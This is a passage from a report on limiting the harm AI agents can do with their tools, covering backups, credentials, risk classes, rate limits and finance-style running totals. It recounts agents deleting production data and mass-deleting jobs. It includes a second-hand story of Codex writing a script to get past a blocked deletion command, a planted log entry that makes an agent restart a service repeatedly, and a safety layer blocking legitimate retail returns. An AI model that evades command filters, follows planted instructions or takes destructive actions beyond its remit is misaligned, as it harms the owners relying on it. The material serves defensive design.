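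The command deleted the live database, the network and the servers. The database held two and a half years of students' homework and projects, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev expected to restore it from the previous night's backup, but the automatic backups were gone too. To get a quick response from AWS support, he had to buy a plan that added about 10% to his cloud bill. Support found a copy that he couldn't see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

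Fortune (2026) traced the deletion to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That explains why the command ran against the wrong system, but not why the loss was so large. In an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev said the development and production versions of the platform shared one state file, so a single command could destroy both.

Before that night, Grigorev would probably have estimated the unrecoverable share at near zero. Counting only the backups he could restore himself, it was 1. Both Grigorev and PocketOS recovered their data from hidden copies at the provider, but an owner shouldn't count on such a copy unless the provider has promised to keep one.

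Recovery tools built into agent software are also unreliable. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) collected 128 public reports of people using them on real work, and classed 45 as failures and 54 as partial recoveries. In one case, a "revert" command in the coding tool Kilo Code undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined reports of agents damaging files. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 23% described total data loss and another 17% partial loss. People are more likely to post about failed recoveries than successful ones, so these figures probably overstate the risk, but they are still a good reason to test a restore before relying on it.

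Whether an action can be safely undone can also change with time. In experiments with files and databases, Waghmare and Sufi found that recovery depended on what the software had saved beforehand, what had changed since, and which recovery method the user chose. A copy of a customer record saved in the morning can be used to undo a mistake made at noon, but restoring it in the evening might also erase a correct change of address made that afternoon.

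### Reducing the damage

Narrow credentials reduce the number of objects an agent can reach. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several ways to narrow them: limiting the tools the agent can see, allowing a tool only when the current step needs it, and restricting the arguments the agent may supply, the data it gets back, and the authority it can pass to a sub-agent. Restricting arguments matters because, as the Supabase case showed, the same command can be harmless or disastrous depending on the address it receives.

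Permissions can also be too narrow. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a summary of a year of internal deployments. Tightly restricted agents reasoned from incomplete information, while small mistakes by agents with broad permissions had large consequences. The paper's remedy is to separate reading from writing, using a credential with broad read access to study the problem and a narrower one to make the approved change. This protects the data from deletion, but the agent could still disclose the data it can read.

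Credentials that expire quickly help when keys leak or agents find them in forgotten files, because the keys soon stop working. *CreepScope* (2026) separates checking each action from limiting how long authority lasts, because an agent can pass every check and still keep access it no longer needs. But a short lifetime does little to prevent a fast mistake by an agent that currently needs the credential. A 15-minute token would have lasted about eight times as long as the entire September file deletion.

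Separate environments keep a mistake in testing from reaching production. Grigorev now thinks this works better than blocking particular commands. He described a post in which another coding agent, Codex, was blocked from running a deletion command and wrote a Python script to do the same thing. The story is second-hand, but any filter that recognizes commands by their text has this weakness.

The separation has to be real, unlike that of the September developer's test folder, which was full of links to live files. Even strong isolation can fail, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from an incident in July that the company shouldn't rely on it alone for highly capable models. Isolation also doesn't help when the agent's job is in production, such as answering a shop's customers.

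Backups reduce the share of the loss that can't be recovered, provided that the agent can't delete them. If the same credential works on both the live data and the backup, the agent can destroy both. The safest arrangement is to keep backups in a separate account whose credentials the agent never holds and can't obtain. Grigorev now exports a copy every night to storage that Terraform doesn't manage. Another nightly job builds a new database from the automatic backup and runs a simple query to check that it works. But he kept a single AWS account to save effort, so a credential with full power over that account could probably still reach everything. Backups also miss whatever changed since the last copy, and the business may have to close while somebody restores the data.

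A delay before deletion, like Railway's 48 hours, works only if someone notices the mistake in time and the agent's credential can't cancel the delay. It doesn't help if the agent overwrites the data instead of deleting it. Grigorev turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, but acknowledged that anyone with the right access can switch it off by command. The protection prevents many accidents, but it won't stop an agent that switches it off to finish a task.

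Write-once storage is stricter because nobody can change or delete a stored copy until a set date, although some products have a weaker mode that privileged accounts can override. It protects only data that has already been copied there, and it preserves bad data along with good. The owner also can't delete a customer's details before that date, even if the customer asks.

Restoring data doesn't undo a disclosure. If an agent emails a shop's customer list to a stranger, the shop can't take it back. The owner can replace a leaked password but not a customer's home address. The only protection is to limit in advance what data the agent can read and where it can send it.

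### The shop's estimate

The shop's agent holds three credentials: a payment key, a database login and an email key. A review finds that the database login can also delete the nightly backups. For illustration, we also assume that the agent takes a step every 10 seconds at full speed and that staff need 30 minutes to notice a problem and stop it. In that time the agent can take 180 steps, which cost $9 in tokens, well within the $20 cap.

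The shop has 50,000 orders on file, and each lost record costs $2 to rebuild. It has 20,000 customers, and each email with a wrong promise costs $5 to correct. It has 400 past payments large enough for a $500 refund, and it expects to recover a fifth of any money refunded by mistake. It assumes it would recover nothing from the worst single refund, since one customer may keep the money.

| Operation | Objects in reach | Reached in 30 minutes, at one per step | Loss per object | Share not recoverable | Loss from repeated calls | Loss from the worst single call |
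|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a refund | 400 | 180 | $500 | 0.8 | $72,000 | $500 |
| Delete an order | 50,000 | 180 | $2 | 1 | $360 | $100,000 |
| Email a customer | 20,000 | 180 | $5 | 1 | $900 | $5 |

Without the last column, deleting orders would look like the shop's least serious problem. The refund figure depends heavily on how quickly the staff respond. If nobody stopped the agent before its token budget ran out, it could issue the full $200,000 in refunds, for a loss of $160,000. At ten refunds per step, it would reach that total in under seven minutes, long before the staff could react.

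The shop can remove most of the deletion risk cheaply. It replaces the database login with one that can edit only a single order per call and can't delete anything. It also moves the nightly backups to an account only the owner can use. If the agent somehow got an administrator's password and deleted the table, the shop would lose at most a day's new orders. At 200 orders a day, that is $400, plus the cost of closing while the shop restores the rest.

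The table has no row for disclosure because the shop can't put a sensible price on it. The shop can still restrict each lookup to the customer who wrote the ticket, so that a misdirected reply exposes one person's details instead of those of thousands of people.

None of this helps with refunds, because the agent needs to issue them to do its job. A payment key that permits only refunds still allows 180 refunds of $500 in half an hour.

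## Sorting actions into risk classes

An agent can make too many different calls for anyone to write a limit for each one. The shop's agent can refund any amount up to $500 on any past payment, and no two of its emails are the same. Owners therefore sort calls into risk classes, which are groups of calls treated the same way because they could do similar harm and are similarly reversible. The software that runs the tools has to determine the class before each call, so the sorting rules can use only what that software can check.

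### Why the tool's name is not enough

The simplest rule classifies each tool by its name. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how models choose tools, used keywords to classify 920 of 968 tools as low-risk, 27 as medium-risk and 21 as high-risk. It rated "run-code" medium-risk and "python_exec" high-risk, although both names suggest a tool that runs whatever code it receives. In *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026), three language models rated each tool's risk from 1 to 5 based on its description as well as its name.

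Both methods give a tool the same rating no matter how the agent uses it. But one email tool may be able to delete either a single draft or every message that matches a filter. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) instead assigns a class to each call, meaning the tool together with its arguments.

Malhotra described a cleanup agent at Anthropic that shows why a command's arguments matter. The agent had listed computing jobs it considered no longer useful and was about to delete them. One stage of its command produced no output, which removed the filter, so the command matched every job. It deleted about 200 jobs in 90 seconds, affecting the work of roughly 20 engineers. Some were long training runs that may not have saved their progress. A risk class based only on the tool would have been the same for the intended cleanup and the actual deletion.

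Sometimes the software also needs to look something up to classify an action. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) rates the severity of agents' actions from 0 to 5. Canceling a calendar event scores 3 if it affects only the user's own side and 4 if outsiders are attending. The tool call names only the event, so the software has to check the guest list.

Waghmare and Sufi start each tool in the class of the worst thing it can do. They move a call to a lower class only if it matches a narrow form that someone has identified as safer, and a call with missing arguments stays where it is. Tools that the software doesn't recognize go in the highest class. They don't treat the absence of a dangerous word as evidence of safety. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes something.

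### Chen's seven classes

The most detailed set of tests comes from Chen's pricing scheme, the Actuarial Action Interface. It has seven classes, and the software goes down the list and stops at the first match:

| Class | Test | Example from customer service |
|---|---|---|
| External commitment | Binds an outside party | Emailing a customer |
| Large payment | Moves more money than a fixed cap | Issuing a refund |
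| Small payment | Moves money, up to the cap | Issuing a coupon |
| Destructive change | Overwrites or removes data irreversibly | Permanently deleting an account |
| Reversible change | Overwrites or removes data, but someone can restore it | Updating an address |
| Addition | Only adds data | Saving an internal note |
| Read-only | Changes nothing | Viewing an order |

When an action meets more than one test, the order of the tests determines its class. A wire transfer that also notifies a vendor counts as an external commitment rather than a large payment. Chen reasons that the loss from a payment can at least be estimated, but the software cannot cancel an obligation to somebody else on its own, whatever its budget.

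The tests use the tool description supplied with the system and ignore what the model writes about its request, so an agent can't move a refund into a lower class by calling it a correction. The cap on small payments is fixed because, if it grew with the remaining budget, large refunds could count as small when an agent had plenty of budget left. A $5,000 refund and a $50,000 refund are both large payments, but the second uses more of the budget.

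The class also determines the safe default, which is the weaker action that replaces a refused one. For a large payment, the safe default is to draft the payment for a person to approve.

One weakness is that read-only actions, additions and small payments carry no charge. If the shop set the cap on small payments at $50, its agent could issue 400 refunds of $50 in a day, or $20,000, without using any of its budget. Chen's design treats one refund split into five as a single exposure, but that rule doesn't cover 400 refunds to different customers. Additions can be costly too. If the shop's warehouse ships whatever appears in the order table, a new row can send goods to a stranger. For read-only actions, Chen keeps a separate budget to track privacy risks but doesn't put a price on them.

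Applying the tests also requires judgment. In examples from an airline benchmark, Chen classifies "book_flight" as a large payment and "book_reservation" as an external commitment, although both appear to commit the airline to carrying a passenger. Whoever sets up the system has to decide what counts as binding an outside party.

### Schemes with fewer classes

Younesi sorts actions into four tiers. R0 covers reading, and R1 covers reversible changes with little impact, such as saving an email draft or renaming one's own file. R2 covers actions that outsiders can see or that affect money or privacy. R3 covers actions that are destructive or otherwise hard to reverse, such as permanently deleting a file.

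Younesi built the tiers for StepGate, a program that decides when a small model should hand a step to a larger one, and calls them a research annotation rather than a security standard. The tiers showed no clear benefit in a test on 52 tasks. StepGate succeeded on 82.7% of the tasks both with and without the risk information when it handed over the same number of steps. The share of wrong, risky actions was 3.8% with the information and 5.8% without it, a difference of one action.

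Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, use three levels with numerical weights: 0 for low risk, 1 for medium and 4 for high. Low-risk tools only read or work on the agent's own notes. Medium-risk tools make reversible changes to the user's data. High-risk tools do something irreversible, transfer value or affect outsiders. The weights help the software choose among sequences of tools that reach the same goal. It picks the sequence with the lowest score:

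score = number of steps + λ × sum of the risk weights

The operator chooses λ, which sets how strongly the software avoids risk. At the default of 2, a sequence with one high-risk step scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, while two medium-risk steps score 2 + 2 × 2 = 6. The software prefers the lower score, so it takes the longer, safer route. Three medium-risk steps would also score 9, tying with the single high-risk step.

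The gap between 1 and 4 is meant to stop the software from choosing one irreversible action over a short series of reversible ones. Iyer and Suresh Babu say that 4 is the smallest whole number that makes a high-risk step weigh more than two medium-risk ones, but 3 would also do this. They report the same results with 3 or 5 if λ is adjusted to compensate. The order of the weights and a wide enough gap matter more than the exact number.

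These weights would work poorly as the amounts deducted from an action budget. Sending an email and deleting a file are both high-risk, so both have a weight of 4, but the shop originally estimated that the worst single deletion would cost $100,000 and a wrong email $5.

The three schemes agree about reading but differ on more serious actions:

| Action | Chen's class | Younesi's tier | Three-level scheme |
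|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a record | Read-only | R0 | Low |
| Save an email draft | Addition | R1 | Medium |
| Email an outsider | External commitment | R2 | High |
| Transfer money | Small or large payment | R2 | High |
| Permanently delete a file | Destructive change | R3 | High |

The same tier name can mean different things in different papers. Waghmare and Sufi also number their classes from R0, but they have five. They put emailing an outsider in the highest class, R4, because nobody can take back a disclosure. Their R2 covers actions that someone can compensate for at a known, limited cost. They suggest that an agent should either ask before taking an R2 action or use a budget approved in advance.

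*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes twelve classes for banks and similar firms. The last covers actions that extend an agent's reach, such as creating sub-agents or granting credentials to another agent. The three schemes in the table have no separate class for these actions but should, because an agent that obtains a broader credential can do things the owner never classified.

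### Does a mistake show, and can the agent undo it?

Malhotra, whose team runs the automated tests for Anthropic's code, sorts actions by asking two questions. The first is whether someone will notice a mistake. Engineers can tell the system to skip an unreliable test and re-enable it later. If an agent wrongly re-enables a broken test, the build fails and somebody skips the test again. If the agent wrongly skips a working test, every check can pass while a bug moves toward production. The team lets the agent re-enable tests, but only the engineer on call can skip them.

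The second question is whether the agent can undo the action by itself, and how much damage a mistake could do. If the agent can undo the action and the possible damage is acceptable, the system logs the action and lets it run. Otherwise the agent needs a second key, an approval or credential that someone else holds.

Malhotra applies this to feature flags, switches that turn part of a product on or off. The agent may turn a feature on for test systems and the company's own staff, watch for bug reports and turn it off again. Releasing the feature to customers requires a separate production key, which the agent doesn't have. The two actions use nearly the same operation, but they belong to different risk classes because the audience argument differs.

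The answers to the two questions can conflict, so an owner who asked only one would misjudge some actions. A single command can reverse a wrongly skipped test, but the mistake is silent, and nobody will run that command without knowing about it. Engineers would soon notice the deletion of the 200 jobs, but nobody can restore a running job once it has been deleted.

Refunds count as quiet actions because a customer who gets too much may say nothing, though one who gets too little will probably write back. Malhotra's rule reserves quiet actions for people, so the shop's agent could not issue refunds. The shop would do better to let the agent issue them within a limit and check a sample.

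"Undo" also needs a strict definition. For Waghmare and Sufi, an exact restoration has three requirements:

- a complete record of the earlier state exists;
- the agent already has the authority to write that state back, without help from another person;
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A log of every change may meet only the first requirement. The third requirement matches a distinction in *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents' behavior, between restoring data and reversing the consequences. If the shop's agent enters a wrong address, it can restore the old one in the database at any time, but that won't bring back a parcel that has already shipped.

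### Scoring reversibility automatically

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, automate part of the undo test. Before a call runs, their program searches for a sequence of other calls that would reverse it. It gives the sequence a score from 0 to 1 and blocks the call if the score is below 0.8 or there is no such sequence. The search is automatic, but a person first has to write down how each tool's effects can be reversed, using five tiers:

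- An exact inverse scores the author's confidence in it, up to 1.
- An inverse that works only under some condition gets the same score if the condition holds at the time, and 0 otherwise.
- A compensating action, which leaves some loss such as a cancellation fee, scores the confidence multiplied by the share that isn't lost.
- An action that irreversibly uses something up scores 0.
- An action with a side effect outside the system scores 0.

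For example, a compensating action with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 10% scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, which passes. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one irreversible step gives the whole sequence a score of 0.

Kang and colleagues tested the program with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model and domain, with and without the program, and compared the average reward, a measure of task success.

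On the airline tasks, four of the six models improved their reward by 0.11 to 0.18, with Llama 3.1 8B rising from 0.291 to 0.473. The two models that had done best without the program got worse, and Qwen3.5 27B fell from 0.660 to 0.541. On the retail tasks, five models got worse, and GPT-OSS 120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Three models improved on the telecom tasks. Overall, only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task type improved.

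The retail losses may be due to blocked returns and exchanges of delivered orders. These were among the calls the program blocked most often there, and it scored them at 0 because they have effects outside the system. Customers often have good reason to ask for a return or an exchange, and an agent that can't process one fails the task.

The airline gains may have little to do with the scoring. Kang and colleagues also tried a version that accepted only exact inverses, and it blocked almost every change because no airline tool had one. In the same set of tests, the reward of one model, Qwen3 8B, improved by 0.087 with this version and by 0.080 with the full version, which judges each call. It is also unclear how much harm the program prevented, because nobody checked which of its 1,745 blocked calls would have been harmful.

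These results are a reason not to block every action that an agent can't undo. In the shop, that rule would stop all refunds and emails. An action budget can instead count hard-to-reverse actions more heavily and still allow a limited number of them.

### How common irreversible actions are

The best available estimate of how often agents take irreversible actions comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through its public interface. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way.

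The figures for human involvement are probably too high. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications and found that they sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Privacy rules kept researchers from reading the underlying data, and Claude often couldn't distinguish real actions from simulated ones.

The 0.8% figure is also a poor guide to any particular business. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where an agent may read and edit files dozens of times in one task. Sampling by call gives such tasks extra weight. If the shop's agent emails each of its 100 customers once and issues 20 refunds, 120 of its 400 daily steps, or 30%, are actions it can't reverse by itself.

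The share may also have grown since Anthropic collected its data in late 2025 and early 2026. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis by Stein of 177,436 published MCP tools, in which tools that directly change outside systems rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026. Many of those changes are reversible, so these figures don't conflict with Anthropic's.

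### What goes wrong

Many tools come without labels. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) examined 98,291 tools on remote MCP servers in July 2026 and found that 26% had none of the four standard labels. A single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and labeled all of them; among the rest, 47.2% had no labels. The label most relevant to risk indicates whether a tool is destructive, but it is meaningful only for tools that aren't read-only. Only 12.9% of all tools had a meaningful one, and 3.1% were labeled destructive.

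*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found even fewer labels on servers that users install on their own machines. Of 2,766 tools in a random sample, 58.8% had no labels. Each server had labels on either all its tools (72 servers) or none of them (122 servers). Putting every unlabeled tool in the highest risk class is the safe choice, but so many are unlabeled that an owner who wants a useful agent will have to classify the tools by hand.

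Labels can also understate risk. Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings differed from the supplier's labels for 118 tools. The label implied a lower risk than the draft for 33 of them and a higher risk for 85. Ten tools labelled read-only were in the draft's highest risk class. The draft may also understate risk, since its reviewer put 67 tools in a higher class and only six in a lower one.

Iyer and Suresh Babu had two people label each tool and took the higher label when they disagreed. They reasoned that too high a label only adds a check, while too low a label can expose a dangerous tool. That makes sense for rare actions, but for common ones the extra checks are a large burden, as the blocked retail returns showed. Labels that are too low do more harm when many agents share them, because each agent can repeat the mistake.

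Even a careful label can be wrong in some circumstances, as in three of Waghmare and Sufi's recovery experiments:

- In Git, which records versions of code, their draft rated saving a new version as restorable. The documented undo worked in ordinary cases. When the user was partway through merging two versions, it restored the files but lost the record of the merge.
- In a database, deleting a newly created table normally reversed its creation. If somebody had added a row in the meantime, the deletion destroyed that row too, although the database then looked just as it had at the start.
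- In a web browser, reopening a closed tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a richer editor was lost in all three.

These were small local tests of selected cases, so they don't show how often such failures happen. But they do show that a tool's supplier can't assign an action a permanent risk class, and that the software may have to check the current state before relying on an undo.

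A series of calls can be riskier than any one of them. An agent that reads a customer's record and then opens an outside web page may leak the record in the page's address. Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge that their labels miss such combinations. Waghmare and Sufi handle this case with a rule that once the agent has read data, any call that could send data out goes in the highest class unless the owner has approved the destination.

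They applied the rule to recordings of earlier benchmark runs. They could identify the action responsible in 29 of the successful attacks. Their rule would have required approval before all 29 of these actions, while a rule requiring approval before any write would have covered 18. On 1,209 harmless runs, their rule would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the write rule. All 11 additional attacks were caught by treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, so the result may not extend to other kinds of attack.

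### The shop's classes

The shop sorts its agent's calls into five classes. "Free" calls change nothing outside the shop's drafts and notes. "Undoable" calls make changes that the agent can reverse itself in time. "Minor" calls make lasting changes, but one mistake costs little. A mistake in a "major" call costs more. "Owner only" calls are those the agent's credentials no longer permit. The shop separates small refunds from large ones at $50, somewhat above its $30 average.

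| Call | Chen's class | Would a mistake show itself? | Can the agent undo it alone? | Shop's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order of the customer who wrote the ticket | Read-only | Rarely | Nothing to undo | Free |
| Save an email as a draft | Addition | When somebody reads it | Yes | Free |
| Change the address on an order that ships tomorrow, with the old address saved | Reversible change | Not before delivery | Yes, until it ships | Undoable |
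| Change the address on an order that ships within the hour | Reversible change | Not before delivery | Probably not in time | Minor |
| Email the customer who wrote the ticket | External commitment | Often, in the customer's reply | No | Minor |
| Refund $50 or less | Small payment | Usually only if it is too low | No | Minor |
| Refund more than $50 | Large payment | Usually only if it is too low | No | Major |
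| Email anyone else | External commitment | Perhaps never | No | Major |
| Delete one order or all of them | Destructive change | When somebody looks for an order | No | Owner only |

The two address changes use the same tool and could have identical arguments apart from the order number. The software has to look up the shipping time to tell them apart. Chen's test puts both in the same class because the old address is still on file.

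Chen's scheme also puts both kinds of email in the same class. The shop separates them by checking whether the recipient's address matches the one on the ticket. A wrong promise to the customer who wrote in is easy to correct, but a message to a stranger might disclose that customer's details.

Small refunds are classed as "minor", not "free", so they count against the agent's budget, unlike in Chen's scheme. The software compares the amount in the call with $50 and doesn't need to judge whether the refund is deserved. If the amount is missing or isn't a number, the call counts as major.

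## Setting the limits: counts, rates, totals and prices

A risk class groups calls that the software should treat alike, but the owner must still decide how many an agent may make or how much they may cost. The owner can set a ceiling on each action, a count that refills each period, a limit on the running total of value, or a price for each action that is deducted from a budget. No single method prevents every loss, so most owners need a combination.

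### A ceiling on each action

The shop already has a ceiling of $500 for a single refund. The software compares the amount in each call with the ceiling, so it doesn't need a record of earlier calls. A ceiling works well against gross errors, such as a refund of $3,000 instead of $30.

A ceiling on each refund doesn't stop repetition. If the shop lowered the ceiling from $500 to $100, an agent issuing one refund per step could still refund $40,000 in a day. Repetition can also do harm that no single call does. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a planted log entry makes an agent restart a service again and again. The agent has permission for every restart, but together they keep the service unavailable.

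An agent can also get around a ceiling unintentionally by splitting a $500 refund into five refunds of $100 on the same payment. To prevent this, the software has to add up the refunds on each order and apply the ceiling to the sum.

### A count that refills

Malhotra recommends a limit on every operation that changes something. The agent can make a certain number of changes without asking anyone, and the next call fails with a message that gives the count. The allowance refills over time.

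Programmers usually call this kind of rule a token bucket, though its tokens have nothing to do with text. The owner chooses a capacity B and a refill rate r. The software stores the current balance b, which starts at B, and the time of the last update. When the agent requests an action with charge c at time t, the software follows four steps:

1. Add r × (t − time of last update) to b. If the result is more than B, set b to B.
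2. Save t as the time of the last update.
3. If c is no more than b, subtract c from b and run the action.
4. Otherwise, refuse the action and leave b as it is.

For a simple count, c is always 1. For refunds, c can be the amount in dollars.

The rule allows bursts, and the owner can calculate the largest one. At the start of any period of w hours, the balance is at most B. Refills add at most r × w during the period, and the balance can't fall below zero. So:

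total charges in w hours ≤ B + r × w

An agent reaches this maximum if it spends a full balance at once and then uses each refill as it arrives. With a capacity of 10 refunds and a refill of 2 an hour, it could issue 10 refunds immediately, 12 within an hour and 58 within a day. An owner who multiplied the hourly rate by 24 would expect 48.

A counter that resets at midnight is simpler than a bucket but allows larger bursts. Under a limit of $1,000 a day, the agent could refund $1,000 just before midnight and another $1,000 just after. A bucket that holds $1,000 and refills by $1,000 a day prevents that burst, but the agent could still refund $2,000 over 24 hours. To guarantee no more than $1,000 in any 24 hours, the owner has to choose a capacity B and an hourly refill r such that B + 24r = $1,000.

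In the shop, a capacity of $400 and a refill of $25 an hour would be just enough. Over a ten-hour day, the agent refunds about $60 an hour and regains $25, so the balance falls from $400 to $50 and then refills overnight. But on a busy day, the agent couldn't refund more than $650 in those ten hours.

Another option is to keep a list of the refunds from the past 24 hours and add them up before allowing a new one. The agent can then use the full $1,000 whenever it needs to, but never more than that in any 24 hours. The list takes more storage than a single balance, but that hardly matters for a shop with 20 refunds a day.

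A limit on the number of actions does not catch slow mistakes. If the limit refills by 2 refunds an hour, an agent that issues one wrong refund an hour never reaches it.

### The cap on deletions at Anthropic

Malhotra's cleanup agent, which lost its filter and deleted about 200 computing jobs in 90 seconds, had no limit of this kind. A neighboring team at Anthropic then added one. The jobs ran on a cluster managed by Kubernetes, which can check a request against custom rules before carrying it out. The team's rule caps hourly deletions separately for each kind of resource in each namespace, a named section of the cluster. A person can bypass the cap in exceptional cases, but the bypass does not work inside an agent's session, so the agent has to ask a person to run the command.

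Malhotra estimates that a rate limit would have stopped the deletion after a few tens of jobs. At the rate it was deleting jobs, the agent would have reached a cap of 30 in about 14 seconds, before anyone could react. But the cap has to count jobs rather than commands, because a single faulty command matched every job.

The benefit also depends on how the jobs were spread across namespaces. If the 20 or so affected engineers each had ten jobs in a namespace of their own, a cap of ten deletions an hour per namespace would have allowed all 200 deletions. A second cap on the whole cluster would prevent this. Separate caps for each namespace are still useful because the owner can set higher ones where a mistake affects only the agent's own work and lower ones in shared namespaces.

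Malhotra's team also uses alerts, which don't block anything. One of its agents opened an investigation each time a test job failed. One morning the number of investigations per hour rose well above normal, and the system paged the on-call engineer. Each investigation looked reasonable by itself, but a single infrastructure fault had made dozens of jobs fail with the same error. The team told the agent to look for a shared cause before opening separate investigations, and it did so the next time. An owner can set an alert much closer to normal activity than a hard limit, because a false alert wastes a little of an engineer's time but doesn't stop legitimate work, as a false refusal does.

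### Running totals in finance

A running total adds up the value of the agent's actions and blocks any action that would take the sum past a limit. Unlike a count, it distinguishes a $5 refund from a $500 one. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required stockbrokers in the United States to use such totals since 2011 under its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5.

The rule covers brokers that connect their own or their customers' trading programs to stock exchanges. Some brokers had been letting customers' orders go straight to an exchange without any checks. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker took two minutes to notice, the program would have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

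The rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), combines several kinds of limit. Brokers must reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset threshold for total credit or capital. They must also reject orders that exceed limits on price or size, whether in a single order or "over a short period of time," and orders that look like duplicates. The checks must run automatically, before an order reaches the exchange.

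The SEC required brokers to count an order against the total as soon as they enter it, because rapid orders can build up exposure very quickly. One commenter had wanted to count only completed trades. Since many orders never lead to a trade, the SEC allowed brokers to count open orders at a discount, as long as they keep checking the accuracy of the model behind the discount. The shop should likewise count a refund against the budget when its software sends the request, without waiting for the payment company to confirm it.

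Brokers also have to decide whether trades in opposite directions cancel out. The broker Matrix Executions (2022) adds up the absolute value of a client's orders for the day, so a sale doesn't make room for another purchase. The total resets overnight. The shop faces a similar question when a customer returns a mistaken refund. The returned money reduces the loss, but it shouldn't restore the agent's allowance, because a faulty agent could then send the same money out again.

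The rule doesn't set any figures. The SEC expects brokers to base each customer's threshold on the customer's business, finances and trading patterns, and to adjust it when necessary. It also suggests early warnings when a customer approaches the threshold.

#### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a software fault. The market access rule was already in force, and the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) found that Knight had broken it. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

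The fault was in Knight's order router, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician had not copied new code to one of the router's eight servers. The new code reused an old switch, which on that server still activated a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. While processing 212 customer orders, the server sent millions of orders to the market. In 45 minutes they led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

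Knight had several of the right limits, but none of them stopped the orders:

- The old function had originally kept a running total of the shares traded, and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to an earlier point in the program and didn't retest the function.
- A price ceiling applied to some orders, but not to those that arrived before the market opened for the opening auction, as these 212 had. It also wouldn't have stopped repeated orders at normal prices.
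- The account that collected the unexplained trades had a limit of $2 million, but no software stopped orders when the account passed it.

Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after trades had happened. It didn't display the limits or send automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which spread the fault to them.

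By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and sold $3.15 billion in 74 others. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million within the first second. An automatic check against that limit could have stopped the router almost immediately.

### A price for each action

Knight's loss was about 7% of the $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, so the value an action moves can be a poor guide to the harm it does. Many actions, such as sending an email, have no dollar value. A price solves both problems by charging each action its estimated residual loss if the action turns out to be a mistake.

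The shop expects to recover a fifth of any money refunded by mistake, so it would price a $30 refund at $24. An email to a customer would cost $5, the estimated cost of correcting a wrong promise. The software has no way to identify mistaken refunds and emails in advance, so it has to charge for all of them. The budget therefore limits the loss even if every action is wrong, but correct actions also use it up.

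Prices should allow for bad cases, as they do in Mohammadi's simulation of purchasing agents. If the true losses are k times the prices, a budget of B allows a loss of up to k × B.

The shop couldn't put a sensible price on some harms, such as the disclosure of customers' data, however carefully it tried. Adding up prices also works only if one mistake doesn't make another worse. A false promise emailed to 100 customers may cost the shop more than 100 separate errors if the customers discuss it publicly.

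### Why one pooled budget fails

Once every action has a price, they can all share one budget. In the shop, a day's 20 refunds would cost 20 × $24 = $480 and 100 emails another $500, so a pooled budget would need to be at least $980. Suppose the shop sets it at $1,000.

If the agent regained the ability to delete the order table, this budget might not prevent the deletion. The shop estimated that, with the backups in a safe account, a deletion would cost $400 plus the cost of closing while it restored the data. Someone rushing the estimate could easily leave out the cost of closing, and the deletion would then fit in the budget until the agent had done about three fifths of the day's work.

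A pooled count is even weaker. An ordinary day includes 120 refunds and emails combined, so the limit must be at least 120 actions. That limit would also allow 120 refunds of $500, totaling $60,000, or one command that deletes every order.

If a day's ordinary work uses W, the budget must be at least W, so at the start of the day it also allows any single action with a charge of W or less. The owner could raise the charge for a disastrous action until it exceeds the budget, but this bans the action indirectly. It is clearer to give each kind of action its own limit and require a second key for any action whose worst single loss the owner wouldn't accept. Separate limits also stop a large number of emails from using up the allowance for refunds.

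A pooled total can still be useful as a limit on top of the separate ones. The market access rule similarly combines an overall threshold for each customer with narrower ones by sector or security where appropriate.

### Limits based on past runs

An owner can use records of an agent's work to choose its limits. Du and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Perplexity, built RATION to do this automatically for each task.

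RATION takes some of its limits from the user's request. Before the agent starts, a language model extracts any limits stated in the request. These can restrict the values in a call ("send to this address"), the amount in one call ("at most $200 per transfer") or a total across calls ("at most three emails"). The model doesn't add limits of its own. If a call would break one of these limits, RATION blocks the call and tells the agent which limit applies.

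This approach suits an assistant working for the person who makes the request. The shop's agent gets its requests from customers, and a customer who writes "please refund me $500" shouldn't be able to set the agent's limit, so the shop has to set it in advance.

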